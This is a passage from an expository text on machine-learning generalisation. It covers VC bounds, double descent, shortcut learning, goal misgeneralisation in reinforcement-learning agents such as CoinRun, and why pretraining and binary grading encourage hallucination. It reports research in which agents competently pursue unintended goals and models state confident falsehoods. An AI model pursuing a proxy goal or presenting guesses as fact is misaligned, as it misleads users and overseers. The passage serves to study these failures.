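The formula is useless for an infinite family, and even the family of straight lines that divide a plane into two classes is infinite. But many of those lines classify the examples in any given sample identically, so the number of different ways they can label the sample can replace N.

A family shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of assigning two labels to them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four points form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3. A family with this dimension can label 10,000 points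 in at most about 167 billion ways, out of a possible 2^10,000, a number with over 3,000 digits. The natural logarithm of 167 billion is only about 26, so a margin of a few percentage points is again possible, although the full proof needs an extra step and gives somewhat larger constants.

Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a family has a guarantee of this kind, valid for every distribution P, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat Vapnik's example of the sine curves sin(αx), a family with one parameter but infinite VC dimension. For any labelling of suitably chosen points, a high enough frequency α can make the curve positive and negative in the right places.

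Structural risk minimisation, also due to Vapnik, extends the method to cases where the engineer doesn't know how large a family to use. The engineer lists several families in advance, computes a margin for each, and picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. The example below uses 10,000 training examples and divides the 5% failure probability equally among the three families.

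| Candidates in the family | Lowest training error | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 2.4 points | 14.4% |
| 1 million | 8.0% | 3.0 points | 11.0% |
| 10^100 | 2.0% | 10.8 points | 12.8% |

Empirical risk minimisation over all three families would select the model with 2% training error, whereas structural risk minimisation selects the one with 8% because its guaranteed error on new cases is lower. Engineers seldom compute these margins, which allow for the worst possible distribution and so tend to be far too large. They more often use regularisation, which limits the fit to the training data, for example by adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the theory as the intellectual justification for regularisation.

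### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this theory could not explain why neural networks succeed. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the pictures carried no information about the labels. They then trained standard networks on this data with the same settings that had worked for the true labels. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, all of which reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

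| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised the labels and then did no better than chance on new pictures. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

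A bound based on VC dimension depends on the family of functions and the number of examples, but not on the labels. It must therefore be at least 90 points, which was the gap between training and test accuracy when the Inception network was trained on random labels. The same bound applies to the same network trained on the true labels, where the gap was 14 points, so it is correct but too loose to be useful in either case.

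Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the theory can't be defended by supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the family, with a low VC dimension, because such a part could not have fitted the random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain the results either. Turning off two forms of it lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Regularisation also usually failed to prevent memorisation, although AlexNet could not fit the random labels when large parameters were penalised.

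This is consistent with the mathematics. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a model can do well on one distribution without such a guarantee.

### Double descent

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error suggests that test error should follow a U-shape as models grow, falling at first and then rising as they begin to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error fell again as models grew even larger, a pattern they named double descent.

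One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to train models of different sizes. Each model was a weighted sum of N randomly generated features. As N grew, test error fell and then rose in the usual U-shape until N reached 10,000, just enough to fit every example exactly. At that size the model had no predictive ability. As N grew further, test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Neural networks trained on 4,000 digits behaved similarly, with test error peaking at around 40,000 parameters, or about fifty units in the hidden layer. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also behaved similarly.

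Belkin and colleagues attribute the peak and the second fall to the choice available among models that fit the data perfectly. A family of models barely large enough to fit the data contains essentially one perfect fit, which has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. A larger family contains many, and their procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. In a demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the coefficients on their scale was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. The next section covers how training selects one perfect fit over another.

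The location of the peak depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the model. Adding training data can therefore move a model of fixed size towards the peak and make its predictions worse, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines.

Double descent may have little bearing on the largest current systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the effect is no longer expected under common training practices such as early stopping, and is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. The second fall in error may also depend partly on measuring size by the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Alicia Curth and others on several older methods, but not deep networks, in which the curve becomes a U again when size means the effective number of parameters.

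### Penalising the model instead of the family

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory decades older than these experiments already covers them. He says a learner can use an extremely flexible family of models as long as it has a soft preference for simple solutions, which favours them without ruling out the rest. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The fitted curve is a line when the data lie on one, but it bends to pass through the points when the data are pure noise. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty predicted at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, for every sample size and all three target curves he tried.

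The theory he relies on changes one step of the union bound. The earlier argument gave every candidate an equal share of the failure probability δ. Suppose instead that the engineer assigns each model f a weight w(f) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most one, and gives f the share w(f) × δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

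With a million equally weighted models and 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.9 points, slightly less than before because this version limits error in one direction only. With unequal weights, the family of models can be infinite, and the margin depends on the weight assigned to the model that training selected, not on how many others were available.

A common choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the model's compressed description. The margin then depends, in effect, on the size of the compressed file. A model that compresses to one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, has a margin of 53 points with 10,000 examples and 5.3 points with a million. Training can use any method, and the model can have millions of parameters, provided the final model compresses well.

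This bound separates the two cases in the random-label experiment. Anyone who has the 50,000 pictures and a network that has memorised their random labels can recover all the labels, so the network's description must typically be at least as long as that of the labels, about 166,000 bits. The margin is then over 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing. Real labels have patterns that allow a shorter description. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

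Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Wilson, object that this does not explain why networks generalise. A model can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. The bound is also informative only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. The older theory doesn't need to assume that simple models are more likely to be true.

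The objection does not affect the bound. Once someone has trained and compressed a model, the guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple, provided the examples are independent and the description language was fixed in advance. There is still no explanation for why training on real data so often finds a model that compresses well. Wilson accepts part of this, calling it an open question why larger networks appear to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

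### Bounds for language models

A generalisation bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The new bounds have a much larger n because they count each token (the word or word fragment that a model predicts at each step) as one example, where earlier bounds counted each document. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the new bounds replace Hoeffding's inequality with a result that allows each token to depend on those before it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived bounds that tighten as models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion.

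Non-vacuous bounds can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features active inside a model instead of by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it guarantees a log loss of at most 14.84 bits per token. Random guessing would score 15.62, and the measured loss was 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, and 7.37 bits to guessing among about 165. With less data for the calculation, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing and therefore vacuous. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B was better, at 13.60 bits against 17.97 for random guessing, but it was still more than twice the measured loss of 6.43.

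Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to measured performance. They studied reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, using Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Their bound counts only the change that training makes to the existing model, so only that change has to be small. They trained a teacher model in the usual way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance.

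In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's and within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. Each task had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems. A less compressed update to the same model, made with a standard method, gave only vacuous bounds, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the teacher or to models trained in the ordinary way. The guarantee also requires the original model to be fixed independently of the training problems. Some of the problems came from public datasets, and any that were in Qwen's pretraining data would weaken it.

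Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the problems a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training problems. To get a bound for a different distribution, they need labelled examples from it. Each bound also applies only to the score it was computed for. In the programming tasks, that score was whether a program passed the unit tests supplied with the problem. The bound therefore limits how often the student will fail such tests on new problems of the same kind, and it would still hold if the tests accepted programs that did not do what the user wanted.

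## Which of many equally good solutions training finds

Two models can have the same low loss on both the training examples and new examples from the same source, but behave differently on other kinds of input. The objective can't distinguish between them because it scores outputs only on the distribution it averages over. Which model training produces depends on other parts of the procedure, such as the model's structure and initial weights.

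### No free lunch

Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and each has a correct label of yes or no. A learner sees the labels of five inputs. There are eight ways to label the other three, all consistent with the examples. Any prediction for an unseen input is right under four of these labellings and wrong under the other four. Averaged over all eight, every learning method therefore has an error rate of 50% on the unseen inputs, the same as guessing.

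This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training set. The theorem is consistent with the guarantees in the previous section, which limit the gap between training error and true error but don't ensure that either is low.

In practice, some labellings are more likely than others. Two nearly identical photographs usually show the same animal, so a method that makes this assumption will do better than guessing. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well, and by the theorem no method can learn without it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces inductive bias to the model's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure.

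### A model with two features

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that one feature measures how cow-shaped an object is and another measures how much grass surrounds it. In every training example the intended feature has the value 1, the background feature has the value 3, and the correct output is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the squared loss is

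(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

This is zero whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights. These pairs give different predictions when the background is absent.

| Intended weight | Background weight | Output with both features | Output without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero finds the solution in the second row. If e is the output minus 1, the slope of the loss is 2e for the intended weight and 6e for the background weight, so each step changes the background weight three times as much. The background weight therefore stays three times the intended weight, and the loss reaches zero when they are 0.3 and 0.1. The intended feature then contributes 0.1 to the output and the background contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so removing the background reduces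 the output from 1 to 0.1.

The background's larger value makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight in the output. If an engineer had recorded the same feature in different units, with a value of one third instead of 3, gradient descent would have found weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the background would have supplied only 10% of the prediction. The result also depends on the starting weights. Training on the original values from weights of 0.9 and 0 ends at 0.91 and 0.03, and the output without the background is 0.91.

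In each case, gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The double descent experiments with random-feature models used the same rule to choose among perfect fits.

Log loss has no minimum to reach, because it keeps falling as the weights grow. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the ratios between the weights still converge under gradient descent. When a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, its weights approach the direction of the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the second class in the example has feature values of −1 and −3, that direction is again 1 to 3, and the background still supplies 90% of the score.

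More examples of cows on grass would not rule out any of the solutions in the table, but a single example of a cow without grass would rule out all except the one in the first row.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They demonstrate one with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) and judging by location. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear in any of the four positions, so it had learned to judge by location.

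That network connected every pixel separately to its first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the picture, so it would have had difficulty using location. In this case, changing the architecture would have blocked the shortcut without changing the data or the loss.

The loss can also favour shortcuts. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This happens because the slope from the coin example shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. The slope with respect to the log-odds has size 0.5 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. If the network can answer confidently and correctly from the grass alone, there is almost no slope left to make it learn about cows.

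Some shortcuts are hard to notice. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and could predict reasonably well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Standard image classifiers also rely heavily on texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove opportunities for shortcuts, because the same regularities are present in datasets of any size.

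### Models that tie on held-out data

Shortcuts arise in two ways, which call for different remedies. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the picture, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss on those pictures would use the ink.

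The second way is underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many models with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. One of these models may work as intended without being less accurate, but the procedure has no way to select it. D'Amour and colleagues note that repeated training runs can help distinguish the two cases. If the shortcut improves performance on the training distribution, the runs should all produce the same defect, whereas with underspecification, runs that differ only in arbitrary details can produce models with different defects.

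D'Amour and colleagues give an epidemic forecast as their simplest example. In the standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. A model with 1.3 infections a day for one day and a model with 0.4 a day for ten days both have a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

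D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together in clusters, so researchers who predict a trait from them usually keep one variant from each cluster. The team built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their results varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation, so choosing the model with the best British score would have been little better for non-British participants than choosing at random.

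D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in this way all had accuracies close to 75.9%. The researchers then compared equally good networks on stress tests, which use inputs such as blurred or noisy pictures to reveal a particular weakness. They found important differences between the networks in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

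A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows that such weaknesses can be specific to one network. It concerns large networks with random first-layer weights, in which training adjusts only the second layer and finds the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while hardly affecting the other's.

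### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, the trained model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A policy that fails in a new situation may stop working, or it may keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

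The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

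Because the coin often lies on the agent's path, the agent's success rate can look fairly high. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward in this experiment was correct in every level. The fault was in the training distribution, which contained no level where "get the coin" and "go right" led to different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

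The agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, a second network that the training method used to predict future reward, gave its highest predictions beside the end wall, and these hardly changed when the coin was missing. The policy and the critic had therefore generalised differently from the same rewards.

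Three maze experiments had similar results:

- An agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

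Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for this kind of failure. The training situations must be varied enough for the policy to learn general skills, and some other goal must correlate with reward in training but not afterwards. Neither condition ensures that the policy will learn the wrong goal. The researchers expect this outcome to be more likely when the wrong goal is simpler, or when progress towards it is more frequent, as when an agent finds keys before it can open any chest.

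### What counts as a goal

The word "goal" here describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a policy's actions would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable they would be if it were following a rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first probability is higher than the second but the policy's actual reward is low. In a small test, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

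*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that applies outside reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally. A later section covers the dispute over whether trained systems pursue reward.

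One of the cases Shah and colleagues describe arose by accident in someone else's research. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a bot that knew the order often accompanied it during training. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards. It scored far below a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm.

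Because of this difference, researchers treat the two kinds of failure separately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy with one part that predicts the results of actions and another that rates them. If the ratings are wrong, better predictions make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong result. Improvements that usually help a system generalise may then do nothing, or make the failure worse.

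In another case, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always nearby. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes even after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, did not have this fault.

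A language model showed a similar fault without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations about sums with two unknowns. In each, the computer asked for the missing values and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" as well as the intended one, because each had unknowns to ask about.

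It can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the reward or in how the model generalised from it, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur at once. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating answers were told to put helpfulness first, and might have preferred that answer. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. They also note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these give little information about how common it is.

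### How earlier training affects the learned goal

When developers train a system in several stages, each stage starts with the weights from the one before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of this on 108 small agents. Each learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

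The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores setting the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Features from the first stage kept their influence after the second, even when the second object lacked them. If both objects shared a feature, that feature gained influence and the new feature gained much less than it would have otherwise. The linear model from earlier in this section behaves the same way. Suppose red, black and cross-shaped are features with the value 1, and the output for the current target must be 1.

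| Training | Weight on red | Weight on cross | Weight on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

After training on the red cross, the black cross's shape already gives it an output of 0.5. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between "cross" and "black", and does not lower the weight on red. Brown and Young predict their agents' choices in a related way, by applying gradient steps to a few quantities that represent the influence of each feature.

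It is harder to predict which feature will dominate. Most of these agents relied more on shape than colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually followed colour. Both experiments used simple mazes and small networks, so neither is direct evidence about large language models.

### Rare cases and regret

Adding a few informative examples to the training data may not be enough. In the two-feature example, suppose that 1% of the training pictures show a cow without grass. The weights 0.1 and 0.3 now have an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081. These weights are no longer optimal, but training that stops once the loss falls below 0.01 could still end with them.

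*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a wrong goal require different actions in a fraction α of training situations. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training that only gets within ε of the best average can return this policy.

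In theory, training can avoid the problem by minimising the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best reward any policy could get in the same situation. A policy that can see which situation it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible value of the largest regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the policy's regret is at most ε in every situation, and therefore in any mixture of situations, however rare some of them were in training. Maximising the lowest reward instead would run into the earlier difficulty with unavoidably hard cases, because every policy gets nothing in a maze where the cheese is out of reach.

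Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze tasks. In two of them, a policy trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes learned the intended goal only if about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the wrong goal. In the third, it needed about 1%. The regret-based methods kept a stock of mazes where the current policy's regret seemed highest, and trained on those. In the task where the cheese was usually in a corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of mazes had it elsewhere, and some succeeded with fewer.

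The methods depend on a good estimate of the best possible reward. One version used the highest reward reached so far in training on each maze. With many keys and few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so this estimate was poor. As a result, the more flexible of the two methods did worse than ordinary training. When a program calculated the best reward exactly, that method succeeded in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative. This calculation is possible for small mazes but not for most real tasks.

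A method that only selects from existing mazes can't help if none of them separates the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got good results in that case only when their program could create such mazes by editing others. They also assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations where the goals differ, which is where designers are least likely to have checked it.

As another remedy, Shah and colleagues discuss training several models and asking a person whenever the models disagree. In the two-feature example, weights of 1 and 0 give an output of 1 for a cow on sand, and weights of 0 and 0.333 give an output of 0, so the disagreement would reveal the problem. But this works only if the models generalise differently. Gradient descent from zero gives the same weights every time, and Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across random seeds, so several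 such agents could all make the same mistake.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single average with a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and acceptable threshold. They would judge a model by the share of requirements it fails. A cow detector, for example, might have to keep its error rate below 5% on grass and, separately, below 5% on sand, so that better results on grass could not make up for failure on sand. Engineers would also hold back some requirements from training and test the model on them. By one of their theorems, about 3,500 newly drawn requirements, with ten examples each, are enough to estimate how much worse the model does on new requirements than on the training ones, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Performance here is measured by the squared excess over each threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate applies only to the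 population that the requirements come from, so a detector that relies on grass could still pass if nobody thought to include animals on sand.

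## What next-word prediction and right-or-wrong grading reward

The objective used in pretraining has no term for truth. It depends only on the probability that the model gives to passages of existing text. If M(x) is that probability for a passage x, and P is the distribution that passages come from, the objective is the cross-entropy

L(M) = E [ −ln M(x) ], for x drawn from P

The model computes M(x) by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a passage is the total log loss of its next-token predictions.

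### Entropy plus KL divergence

For any passage, −ln M(x) equals −ln P(x) plus ln(P(x)/M(x)). Averaging both parts over P gives

L(M) = H(P) + KL(P‖M)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the average of −ln P(x). It measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence from the text distribution to the model's distribution, which is zero only when the two are equal. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the distribution of text, whether or not the text is true.

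Suppose that 80% of the passages beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and 20% wrongly continue with Sydney. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.500, the entropy of this distribution. A more truthful model, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has a higher expected loss of 0.929. If the mistake is common in casual conversation and rare in encyclopaedias, the model with the lowest expected loss repeats it in the first context and avoids it in the second.

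The KL divergence also penalises a model far more for ruling out text that occurs than for sometimes producing text that never occurs. A model that gives zero probability to text that occurs has an infinite loss. A model that reproduces the text distribution 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time produces falsehoods that no one ever writes, has a KL divergence of only −ln 0.95, or about 0.051 nats per passage.

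### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. When researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer. Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if that text contained no errors (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026).

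Their argument compares producing valid text with the easier task of recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that P produces only valid ones. Now consider a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from P, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as a classifier in this test. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

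error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model produces is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often P does.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose the classifier accepts an error. The model must give this error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

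Second, suppose that the classifier rejects some valid texts. Their total probability under P is twice their share of the test, because only half of the test comes from P. The model's total probability for all rejected texts, valid or not, is at most δ lower than this. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors must make up the rest. Adding this to the first part gives the bound.

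For example, suppose a model generates statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, none of whom appeared in its training data. Of the 365,000 possible statements, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. A model that treats every date as equally likely gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every statement and misclassifies half of the test, and δ is zero because no statement is above the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

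A model that answers "I don't know" for all 1,000 people makes no errors, since Kalai and colleagues count abstentions as valid. If P always gives a date, this model always produces texts above the threshold and P never does. So δ is 1, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. But the model gives zero probability to the texts P produces, so its cross-entropy is infinite.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

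Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s is the model's total probability for those texts minus their total probability under P, and the size of this slope is δ. The coin example gave the same slope, with heads in place of texts above the threshold. If the model produces such texts 70% of the time and they make up 60% of real text, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment has a δ near zero once training reaches a local minimum.

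A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model can even have a δ of zero without any knowledge of language, by giving every text the same probability. Measurements support the idea that pretraining produces calibrated models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

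A calibrated model can still hallucinate because a user sees a sample from the model's distribution, not the distribution itself. A model with no information about a date is calibrated if it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. But the text it generates contains just one of those days, worded in the same way as a date that appeared a thousand times in the training data.

### Facts that appear only once

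Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model can't know. The probability that the next example will be new is roughly the fraction of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. For example, if ten statements about birthdays include four about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie and one each about two private individuals, then two of the ten appear once, and about 20% of further statements should concern someone new. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and a calibrated model states dates about as often as the text does. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model's error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

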